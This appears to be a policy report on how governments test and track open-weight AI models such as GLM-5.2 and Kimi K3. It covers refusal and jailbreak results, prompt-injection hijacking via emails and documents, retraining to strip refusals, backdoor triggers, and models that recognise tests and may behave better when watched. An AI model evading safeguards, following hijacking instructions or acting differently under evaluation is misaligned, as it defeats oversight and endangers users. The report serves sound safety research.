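CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 covers what the model will agree to do as well as what it can do. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and it resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. CAISI tested the weights as Z.ai published them. People who download the weights can retrain the model or give it better tools, and government testers have published very little about what models can do after such changes.

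### Refusal and detail

CAISI wrote 30 hacking prompts, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It spelled out the purpose because attackers and defenders ask many of the same technical questions. CAISI gave each model the prompts as written, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model.

CAISI scores each answer in two ways. AI graders decide whether it fully complies with the request, and a separate detail score measures the percentage of keywords it contains from a list written for that question. An answer that uses only two of 20 keywords might count as compliant but would score 10% for detail. The second score is useful because a jailbreak can make a model more willing to answer but also make its answers worse. The best jailbreak for GLM-5.2 tended to make the model's responses less detailed.

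For the exploit tasks, which came from ExploitBench, CAISI counted how many messages, up to 300, each model completed before it or its filter refused to continue. Ten tasks is a small sample, since a model that refuses a quarter of such tasks would still complete ten without refusing about 6% of the time. But UK AISI and CAISI saw similar behaviour in Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking a simulated network. GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend on the user stating a bad purpose, which an attacker has no reason to do.

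In biology, GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models and gave more detail, though it complied less often than the other Chinese models. The American models had their developers' filters switched on, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from training.

The biology test doesn't measure accuracy, which matters because a wrong answer may not help anyone. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines uplift as the difference a model makes beyond what a person could find in ordinary public sources, and notes that confident nonsense provides none. Keyword scores are poor at detecting wrong answers. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, planted mistakes in chemistry answers and found that a keyword score caught 10.5% of them, while comparing each answer with reference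 answers caught about half. Expert-checked procedures from a chemistry journal contained about 40% of the expected keywords, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers contained 82%. CAISI's keyword lists may be better, but GLM-5.2's score for detail still can't show whether its biology answers would work.

### No successes for known hijacking attacks

None of the public attacks CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI had 31 of these attacks and combined four malicious tasks with three places to hide the instructions: an email, a calendar event and a document. For each model and combination, it used practice scenarios to find the best attack, then tried that attack on new scenarios. It also ran a program that searches for attacks tailored to each model, but only for one malicious task and one hiding place. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models but fewer than the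 American closed models.

A model that resists every public attack may still be vulnerable to others. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against each. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. GLM-5.2 may therefore be vulnerable to attacks developed for tougher American models. An attacker can also practise on a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, where no provider will notice thousands of failed attempts.

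### What a refusal score is worth

Anyone who has the weights can remove a model's trained refusals, quickly and cheaply according to UK AISI. CAISI tested with prompts alone, so it calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. If a model complies with 10% of malicious requests in a test, the test shows only that an altered copy might comply with anywhere from 10% to 100% of them. Because the answers may be wrong, the lower bound applies only to how easily someone can get them, and not to how much harm they could do.

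Most people use a model as it comes, in an app or through a hosting company. For them, refusals can prevent an accident or discourage an impulsive act. A refusal score is a fair guide to that protection if the testers ran the same version these people use, but that is not always the case. When Anzen Research audited Kimi K3 in August 2026, it warned that some of the refusal results reflected the provider's behaviour as well as the model's.

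A business can rely on the score only until it adapts the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that further training can weaken safeguards even when the data is harmless and commonly used. Z.ai co-wrote this framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. If a bank trains GLM-5.2 on its customer letters, CAISI's refusal score no longer describes the bank's model, and the bank should test it again. The hijacking score has the same limit. Until the bank retrains the model, however, the hijacking score is more useful than the refusal score, because a stranger who sends the bank a malicious email can't change the bank's copy of the weights.

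The refusal score is almost useless for judging the risk from a determined misuser, so officials who worry about such people should look at the capability scores instead. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which limits the risk mainly to well-resourced groups. Retraining does require those resources, but once one group publishes an altered copy, others need only the means to run it.

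### OpenAI's worst-case study

Capability scores can also be too low. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to remove the model's refusals and make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

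After retraining, the model's biology scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The zero greatly understated the model's capability. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, even though Wallace and colleagues had trained it specifically for that.

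Training the model on 264 hacking puzzles hardly changed its hacking results. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and it failed every simulated network attack unless it got hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there was no hidden ability to release. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble using tools.

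OpenAI compared the results with its closed model o3. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and was worse on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two performed about equally on average. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model had not reached "High" capability in either field, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and was deciding whether to release its own product, so an independent repeat of the tests would be valuable.

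Wallace and colleagues also looked at marginal risk, and found that another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the published gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Because they retrained only gpt-oss, they probably underestimated what its rivals could do after similar retraining. They also warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of releases could reach a high level of danger even if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

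### Larger gains from further training in 2026

Later studies found larger gains in hacking ability. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes OpenAegis, a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 trained on publicly recorded software flaws. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports similar work on several open-weight models.

| Source | Starting model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberFactory | Qwen 3.5 | CyberGym, with a one-hour limit | 29.6% | 58.1% |
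| Feyospace-v1 | Three open-weight models | Hacking tasks | 33.2%, 45.5% and 28.3% | 46.2%, 52.2% and 40.1% |
| Feyospace-v1 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Stages of building an exploit | 13.0% | 19.1% |

With the same scaffold, Qwen 3.5 began almost 14 points behind GLM-5.2 on CyberGym's program-crashing tasks. After further training, it was almost 15 points ahead. A government office that tests only the strongest new release would have missed this improvement because it would not have tested Qwen 3.5.

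The gains were much larger than OpenAI's, probably because of the training data and the tests. Wallace and colleagues listed small, incomplete training sets among the reasons they might have underestimated gpt-oss, while OpenAegis was trained on tasks that closely resembled its test. Training on similar tasks may improve a model's score more than its general hacking ability. The smaller gain on exploits supports this, since building a working exploit is harder than causing a crash. Further training can also make a model worse. In the Feyospace comparisons, extra programming training sometimes improved a model's ability to solve hacking puzzles and sometimes reduced it substantially.

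Evidence from other fields is thinner. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that further training narrowed the gap between an open-weight model and an unrestricted closed one on hazardous chemistry tasks by about 40%. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, a biology model whose developers had filtered its training data for safety. Further training improved its predictions of the effects of mutations, but they remained modestly accurate, and the researchers did not consider the model a real-world threat.

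### Better tools and altered copies

An attacker can also get better results from a model without changing its weights. UK AISI believes its July 2026 tests underestimated open-weight models only slightly, but it gives no measurement to support this. The size of the error depends on what the attacker is trying to do. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone breaking into a live network probably could not.

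Scaffolds also improve after a model's release. Wallace and colleagues used a simple scaffold, as did CAISI when it tested GLM-5.2. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier studies in which more elaborate scaffolds that divide a task among several agents improved hacking performance. In 2027, someone could run the same weights with software that did not exist when CAISI tested them, so the 2026 score would be out of date. Retesting older models with the latest scaffolds would show how much this matters, but neither the US nor the UK office has published such a comparison for an open-weight model.

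Most modified versions never get a safety test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that people have trained thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Researchers have also shown that merging models, or rounding their weights to save memory, can make them less safe. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with weights rounded to eight bits, so a company that rounds them further can't be sure its copy will refuse the same requests as the one CAISI tested.

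*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include harmful retraining. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported such a test before release. Neither government office appears to have published results for a frontier model that it had itself retrained.

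Cost is one likely reason. The smallest budget in OpenAI's scenario, a million dollars, is a tenth of CAISI's annual budget. Testing a copy with its refusals removed would be much cheaper, and CAISI could publish the scores without explaining how it made the copy. OpenAI described its methods only in general terms and kept the retrained weights private. A full retraining test would be harder to standardise, because the result depends on the tester's skill and data. Two offices whose scores differed by nine points because of a prompt could differ by much more after each retrained the model.

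### What is secret and what nobody has measured

Governments have good reasons to keep some of this work private. For example, a published list of sensitive biology questions could help people who want to cause harm. But the public assessments also omit some subjects because the testers did not measure them, and outsiders can't always tell whether a subject was kept private or not measured.

| Subject | Published result | What is missing |
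|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2's answers to sensitive biology questions | Compliance and detail | CAISI withholds the questions and did not use this test to measure accuracy |
| GLM-5.2's ability to help make biological or chemical weapons | None, only scores on general science tests | CAISI's work covers both subjects, so it may have private results |
| GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed | None | CAISI did not test it |
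| Kimi K3's biological and chemical abilities | None | The joint assessment covered only hacking |
| Planted behaviours in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 | None | CAISI has not said whether it looked |
| Whether either model recognised the tests | None | The assessments do not mention it |

Testers can publish biology scores without revealing dangerous information. For one of OpenAI's tests, biologists described 52 laboratory procedures they had used and wrote three troubleshooting questions about each. Twelve experts with doctorates answered one question per procedure, which gave OpenAI a human baseline. The procedures were harmless, so a good score does not prove that a model could help someone make a weapon. Such a test would still show far more about GLM-5.2's biological ability than a count of keywords.

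### Planted behaviours

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular trigger. For example, a programming assistant might leave a flaw in its code only when a certain company's name appears. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a backdoor. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, and a tester trying a thousand a second would need almost 32 years to get through them all. Testers who have the weights can also look for signs of a backdoor inside the model, which they can't do through an API.

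CAISI is supposed to look for backdoors in foreign systems, but its GLM-5.2 report includes no test for them and no evidence that the model has one. Even a reliable test of Z.ai's files would not cover every copy of the model. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through several organisations, sometimes in different countries, and that any of them could add a backdoor before publishing its own version.

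### Models that recognise a test

Safeguard scores are useful only if a model behaves the same way outside the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion weights. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the models' internal activity to distinguish test prompts from the kind real users send. The probe's AUROC score was above 0.7 for every model, which means that, given one prompt of each kind, it would rank them correctly more than 70% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

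This shows that the models contain information about whether a prompt looks like a test, but not that they behave differently because of it. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found similar signals in 11 models, and in two of the three model families the signals did not grow steadily with size. The models' internal representations also did not always match their behaviour. Anzen Research reported that Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and is far larger than the six models in the first study, recognised tests almost every time, even when it did nothing wrong. That finding comes from a single audit and needs confirmation.

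If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, its refusal and hijacking scores will be better than its behaviour in real use. CAISI's hijacking test could be easy to recognise, because the agent works in a simulated office with invented emails and documents. CAISI and UK AISI could check this by running a similar probe on any model whose weights they have downloaded. They could then compare how the model behaves on the tasks that look most and least like tests.

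### UK AISI's list of open problems

The paper by Casper and colleagues sets out 16 technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, in five groups. UK AISI lists the paper among its own research, and four of the paper's 22 authors work there.

| Area | What researchers still need to learn |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which dangerous abilities developers can prevent by filtering the data; how to filter enormous datasets in many languages; whether models can develop dangerous abilities from harmless data |
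| Training methods | How to make models resist harmful retraining; how to change specific beliefs without side effects; how to stop models from using dangerous information they look up |
| Tests of modified models | How to make such tests comparable; which modifications represent the worst case; which attacks and defences are worth testing; how to test thousands of models |
| Gradual release | Whether outsiders can reconstruct weights a developer holds back; how to make partly private models fast enough; whether special hardware or encryption is practical |
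| Tracking | How to identify a model, trace its origins and verify how it was trained |

Better filtering of training data could make government tests more informative, because a model that never learned a dangerous skill should be harder to retrain than one that only refuses to use it. Some researchers have greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology this way, but OpenAI found no clear effect on biology scores when it included about half as much of several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training as in that of its closed model o4-mini. Filtering also does little when a model can look up the missing information. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given the relevant text.

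Defences added after the main training have done worse. Their inventors often report that a model withstands retraining on thousands of harmful examples, but Casper and colleagues know of no outside test in which a model withstood more than several hundred steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models as immature. Until these methods improve, a government office that wants to know how dangerous a published model could become will have to test a modified copy as well.

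## What can be tracked after release besides test scores?

Anyone can look up how often a model is downloaded from Hugging Face. Researchers can also count the new models people build on it and estimate its share of hosted traffic. NTIA listed adoption among its suggested indicators, and the White House later told CAISI to measure the use of foreign AI systems. These figures measure how far a model has spread but give officials very little information about harm. For that, officials depend on investigators who catch an attack and can identify the model the attacker used.

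### Downloads

In September 2025 NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. January was a low starting point because DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, on the 20th of that month. Downloads of other open models were growing quickly too. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 of the main open language models, and their combined downloads rose sixfold in the year to March 2026.

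By then Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times since November 2023, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million downloads. Other Chinese models spread much more slowly. Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as R1 did in its first month, according to CAISI.

*Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports Alibaba's claim of more than 3 billion downloads in six months. The article compares this with Hugging Face's 2026 counts of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, but the figures probably don't measure the same thing. Alibaba's claim averages more than 500 million downloads a month, while Lambert and Brand counted 154 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in February, the month Qwen3.5 came out. Alibaba may have counted downloads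 from its own platform, ModelScope, or kinds of model that Lambert and Brand leave out.

Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts requests for one small file, usually the one that holds the model's settings, according to its *Models Download Stats*. It includes requests that only ask for information about the file, so a program checking whether its saved copy is current can add a download without receiving any weights. The site also counts repeat requests from the same user, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*.

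Download counts don't reliably show how many people use a model. A software team whose automatic tests fetch a small model 50 times a day would add 1,500 downloads in 30 days but no new users. A hospital that downloads a large model once and lets 5,000 employees use it would add one download. Hugging Face has also received tens of millions of requests from coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, rather than directly from people.

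Models with fewer than ten billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. An official worried about cyberattacks should care more about a very large model like Kimi K3, which will never be downloaded as often. Lambert and Brand therefore also compare each model's downloads with a target for its size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reached roughly 17 to 20 times its target, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 fell well short of theirs.

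Active interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face (2026), so comparisons between models should use the same number of days after each release, as CAISI did with Kimi and R1. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives weekly download counts from June 2020 to August 2025, which researchers can use to check whether a sudden rise is unusual.

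All-time download counts can fall. Users in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* discussed counts that had dropped overnight, perhaps because Hugging Face had corrected them. Lambert and Brand report over 3 billion total downloads in one place and 2.04 billion in another. They removed suspicious spikes from their older data, which may explain the difference.

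Better data exists but isn't public. An organisation that publishes models can pay Hugging Face for a log of individual requests, with the country and a scrambled user ID or internet address. DeepSeek could therefore know much more about where its models go than CAISI can learn from the public counter. Hugging Face could narrow this gap by publishing the approximate number of separate downloaders in each country, without identifying anyone.

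### Derivative models

A derivative is a model made by training, merging or compressing published weights. Derivatives are better evidence of use than downloads because making one requires working with the original model, but counts of them vary widely.

In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) counted over 100,000 Qwen derivatives in March. The same month, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in the Qwen family, or over 200,000 including every model tagged with Qwen's name. In August, Hugging Face counted 151,448, according to Constellation Research, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. A government that compared Hugging Face's lower March figure with Alibaba's August figure would conclude that the number had nearly tripled in five months. Comparing the same March figure with Hugging Face's August figure would suggest a rise of about a third.

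Other developers have far fewer derivatives. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* gives 27,000 for Meta's Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek. CAISI considered derivatives in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. Daily Security Review reports that, by some measures, modified Chinese models already outnumbered the contributions of the major American providers combined.

Lambert and Brand find derivatives using a tag that names the original model, which someone who wants to hide a model's origin can leave out. They exclude copies that people have only repackaged to run on their own computers and models with five or fewer downloads, but spam still distorted their figures for June 2024.

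The count also excludes private work. Anysphere's coding model adds at most one derivative to Moonshot's count, no matter how many programmers use it. When people download a volunteer's compressed copy, the original developer's download total doesn't rise. Independent developers accounted for 39% of all Hugging Face downloads in 2025.

The total's main weakness as a measure of risk is that it includes both versions compressed for laptops and versions trained to stop refusing requests, without distinguishing them. Qwen gained roughly 180 to 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, too many for a government office to test. But uploaders often advertise the removal of refusals by putting "uncensored" or "abliterated" in a model's name. A monthly count of those models and their downloads would be easy to produce and much more relevant to misuse than the total.

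### Traffic through hosting services

Hosting companies can measure how many tokens (units of text) a model processes, which is closer to actual use. The best public figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. Lambert and Brand found that among the ten busiest open models on OpenRouter each month, Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

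Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, when DeepSeek had 31.1% and Xiaomi 27.2%. Zero means that no Meta model made the top ten, though people may still have been using them. Qwen leads in downloads and DeepSeek in hosted traffic, probably because many people can run a small Qwen model themselves but need a hosting company for a large DeepSeek one.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical of everyone who uses open models. Its data leave out, for example, a bank that runs a model on its own servers or buys access directly from a cloud company. A free trial or one very large customer could also change a model's share. Token counts are also a poor measure of danger, because a useful answer about a weapon might take a few hundred tokens, while a coding agent may use millions in an afternoon on ordinary work.

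### What a private copy hides

A model running on a private machine sends no usage data to its developer, Hugging Face or any government. Nobody outside knows whether the owner has used it once or a million times, or whether they have changed it. The difference from a closed model is largest after an attack, when investigators would have less to examine.

| Question | Closed-weight provider | Company hosting an open model | Private copy |
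|---|---|---|---|
| Who used the model? | Account and payment records | The same, for its own customers | Only the owner knows |
| What did they ask? | Prompts and answers, within privacy limits | Whatever the company chooses to keep | Only records the owner keeps |
| How much do people use it in total? | Known | Known only for that company's service | Unknown |

Anthropic has a tool called Clio that finds patterns in how people use its Claude models. Even with such a tool, a provider can't be certain what a user intends. A request to scan a network for weaknesses looks much the same whether it comes from an administrator or an intruder. The provider can look at the account's other requests, though, and an investigator can later ask the provider for records. If the user ran a private copy of an open-weight model, the investigator would need the computer it ran on.

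The most capable open models are somewhat easier to observe in use than small ones because of their size. Kimi K3 would take up about 1,400 gigabytes even with each weight rounded to four bits, so most people who use it need a hosting company, which could keep logs. A well-funded group can instead rent processors and run the model itself, in which case the cloud company would have a customer name and a bill, but not necessarily any prompts. Size will stop helping once developers fit the same ability into a smaller model.

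### NIST AI 800-4

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) reports CAISI's study of how organisations monitor AI after they put it to use. CAISI held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium respectively. (These add up to 216, although the report gives a total of over 250.) Staff also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments into themes, and CAISI settled on six categories of monitoring.

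The last column of the table applies those categories to a downloaded copy.

| Category | What it covers | When no provider is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The organisation running the copy can test this |
| Operational | Whether the service stays reliable | The same organisation can measure this |
| Human factors | How people interact with the system, and its quality and transparency | The organisation can study its own users, but nobody can combine results it doesn't share |
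| Security | Attacks and misuse | A careful operator can log attacks, but a malicious one won't report itself |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | The operator can check itself, but the developer can't check the operator |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Researchers need outside evidence, such as incident reports |

Most of this advice for operators assumes that someone is responsible for the system. It suits a hospital running its own copy of Qwen, but it doesn't help against a criminal running the same model, who is both the operator and the threat. Rao and colleagues recognise this difficulty in discussing large-scale impacts, where a workshop participant calls open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

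Several of their other findings apply especially to open models. Developers usually don't know how people use their models unless the companies deploying them pass the information on. Participants also pointed out that people can retrain models to produce child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations don't monitor for such breaches of their terms. Users can easily remove watermarks from AI-written text, and someone with the weights can avoid adding them.

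Rao and colleagues deliberately left adoption and the spread of models out of NIST AI 800-4, so it has no guidance on interpreting downloads or derivatives. It is meant to document problems, and practitioners repeatedly asked CAISI for methods to solve them. For open-weight models, the most useful next step would be a common form for reporting incidents, because that doesn't require a provider's cooperation.

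### Documented misuse

Two cases from 2025 show what investigators can learn when they find an open-weight model in malicious software, and how easily they can be misled.

In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency team, described malicious software called LAMEHUG that attackers had emailed to government officials. The software sent written requests to one of Alibaba's Qwen coding models through Hugging Face's hosting service, then ran the commands the model returned. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments associate with Russian military intelligence. Investigators could identify the model because each request had to include its name.

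The following month the security company ESET announced PromptLock, which it described as the first known ransomware powered by AI. PromptLock used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b through Ollama, a program for running models on your own computer. It turned out to be a research prototype from New York University, so anyone who recorded the announcement but missed the correction would have counted an attack that never happened.

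Ding and Anderson report a CrowdStrike finding about attackers' use of a DeepSeek model. This finding is broader because it covers several countries, but the number of countries can't show how many attacks succeeded, or how many would have succeeded without the model.

Incident databases could in principle show whether such cases are becoming more common. The OECD, the Partnership on AI and MIT each run one. But as Rao and colleagues note, each database has its own criteria, and participants in CAISI's workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. The number of entries can therefore rise because journalists have become more interested, or stay flat while attackers get better at hiding.

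### Attribution and delay

Investigators can link an attack to a particular model when the model's name appears in the attacker's software, when a hosting company has records, or when police seize a computer. This is much harder if the attacker asks a private model for code and copies the result into an ordinary program. The code may look machine-written, but that is weak evidence of which model wrote it. Derivatives also complicate attribution, because a model with a new name may be a lightly altered Qwen.

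Firmly identifying the model used in an attack doesn't establish its marginal risk, meaning how much it added to what the attackers could already do. The attackers behind the LAMEHUG malware used Qwen, an open-weight model, to produce commands for collecting information and files from a computer, but a competent programmer could have written those commands in advance. The malware therefore doesn't prove that the model made the attack possible.

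The evidence also comes late. Alibaba released that Qwen model in November 2024, about eight months before CERT-UA's report. One case can't establish a typical delay, but CAISI's longest estimate of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best American models was also eight months. By the time investigators describe the misuse of one model, developers may well have released a much stronger one.

A rise in attacks is hard to recognise when few are publicly reported. Suppose attackers use open-weight models in 200 break-ins a month, and investigators publicly name the model in 1% of them, an average of two reports a month. If the number of break-ins doubles, the average becomes four, but even without any increase, chance would produce four or more reports in about one month in seven. Officials would need many months of consistent reporting to be confident that anything had changed.

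Misuse reports are therefore unlikely to reveal a rise in harm early enough for a government to prepare, unless the rise is very large or a member of a criminal group reveals it. They are better evidence of how attackers use models they already have. For instance, a company that learns of software like LAMEHUG can look for unexpected connections from its computers to AI hosting services. To make the reports comparable, national cyber agencies could ask investigators of break-ins to record whether they found a model's name, whether the model ran on a hosting service or a private machine, and what it did for the attacker.

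## Can tests of today's models warn about later releases?

Tests of closed-weight models give officials a rough idea of what open-weight models may do several months later. In 2026, Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview gave roughly the right date for when open models would gain one hacking ability. Tests of successive open-weight releases show how fast those models are improving, but the trend did not predict a large jump that year. Some developers also sell access to a model before they publish its weights, which gives governments a few days to test it. The government test results for Kimi K3 came out four days before its weights were due.

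### Why other developers catch up

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts from the fact that training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year as processors and training methods improve. More organisations can then afford such a model (the "access effect"), and each organisation gets a better model for the same money (the "performance effect"). The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach a new ability first and have more advanced models by the time others reach it. By testing the leaders' models, a government can learn which abilities other organisations' models are likely to have later.

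How long other developers take to catch up with the leader depends on how much less they spend. NTIA cited a rule of thumb that the cost of a given capability falls by three quarters each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would catch up in about 20 months (4^*t* = 10, with *t* in years), and a developer that lags by four to seven months would be spending 45–63% as much as the leader. Chinese developers probably spend less than that, since thezvi expects DeepSeek's shortage of computing power to cause it increasing trouble. If so, either costs fall faster than the rule of thumb implies, or followers save money in other ways, such as learning from the leaders' published research or from their models' answers.

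Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the delay between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She argues that governments cannot stop an ability from spreading for long once it starts to get cheaper. But the first model to demonstrate the ability shows everyone that it is possible, and society can use the delay to adapt. AISI makes a similar argument about hacking, and calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders with access to the best closed models.

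Defenders have less time to prepare than the full lag, because they can start only once someone has tested the closed model and told them the results. UK AISI reported on Mythos Preview in the month Anthropic announced it, so defenders had nearly the whole lag. But AISI didn't report GPT-6 Astra's success on the institute's hardest cyber range until 1 December, when the model had already been out for some time.

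### A forecast from Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a small company network. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, one should have completed it between August and November.

Kimi K3 did so in July, in one of ten runs. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Moonshot's deadline for releasing Kimi K3's weights was 27 July, 111 days later. The forecast was therefore 11 days too late, which is very good for a forecast of this kind.

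The same ten runs also support a less alarming reading. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 averaged by Opus 4.6, so by that measure it had caught up with the February model but not the April one.

The date depends on whether "can complete it" means completing it once or completing it reliably. The table applies the lag of four to seven months under several definitions.

| What the model has to do | Closed-weight model that did it | Forecast for open-weight models | What happened |
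|---|---|---|---|
| Reach about step 16 of The Last Ones on average | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | June to September | Kimi K3, July |
| Complete the range at least once in ten runs | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | August to November | Kimi K3, July |
| Complete it in most runs | Mythos Preview, May 2026 | September to December | No published result |
| Build a full browser exploit in more than a tenth of attempts | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | August to November | GLM-5.3, late August |

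The May date comes from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), which reports that Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts. It had succeeded three times in UK AISI's April test. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Chance could also explain why Kimi K3 finished once and Opus 4.6 never did. If each model had a 5% chance of finishing on any run, and each got ten runs, one model would finish at least once and the other not at all in about 48% of comparisons. Kimi K3's single success is good evidence that an open-weight model can finish the range, but poor evidence that Kimi K3 is more likely to finish it than Opus 4.6.

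Officials should choose the definition that fits the attacker they have in mind. Occasional success is enough for a criminal who tries the same attack on hundreds of small companies, but not for someone who wants to get into one well-guarded network.

### The open-weight models of August to December

GLM-5.3 fits the forecast best. Its weights came out around 28 August, 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's tests found the two models about equally good at building browser exploits. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that the models Anthropic had expected in April "have now arrived". The researchers also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on.

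The evidence on whole networks is less clear. The Straits Times reports that in Irregular's simulations, GLM-5.3 got into protected services, found other routes through the networks and coordinated work on several machines. It completed three scenarios "at least once", which again doesn't show how reliably it can do so.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, Tencent's Hy4 and Amazon's Ergo came later, but no result on The Last Ones appears to be public for any of them or for GLM-5.3, so nobody outside the testing offices can say whether an open-weight model could complete the range in most runs by December. Money is probably not the obstacle, since ten full runs would cost about $460 at the price UK AISI gave for GLM-5.2.

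Barry's and CAISI's estimates of GLM-5.3's cyber lag both fall within the range UK AISI published before the model existed, so the range held for at least one more release. UK AISI had said it could not predict whether open models would repeat the April jump. In published tests, GLM-5.3 has repeated it only for browser exploits.

### An ability is not yet a harm

A forecast can be right about a model's capabilities and still mislead people about the consequences. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold set by Mythos Preview and that more than a month later there was little public evidence that much had changed. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects earlier warnings, including the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement that Mythos in criminal hands "would be an actual disaster". Lambert thinks an accidental release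 of Mythos's weights in April would have sped up existing trouble without creating a new kind of risk.

By 30 October Lambert was less confident. That month had brought so many disclosures of critical software flaws that people called it "Black October". Disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because defenders also use these models to find flaws, and a reported flaw can be fixed. Lambert also describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a web page that could steal files from visitors using Firefox, though an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

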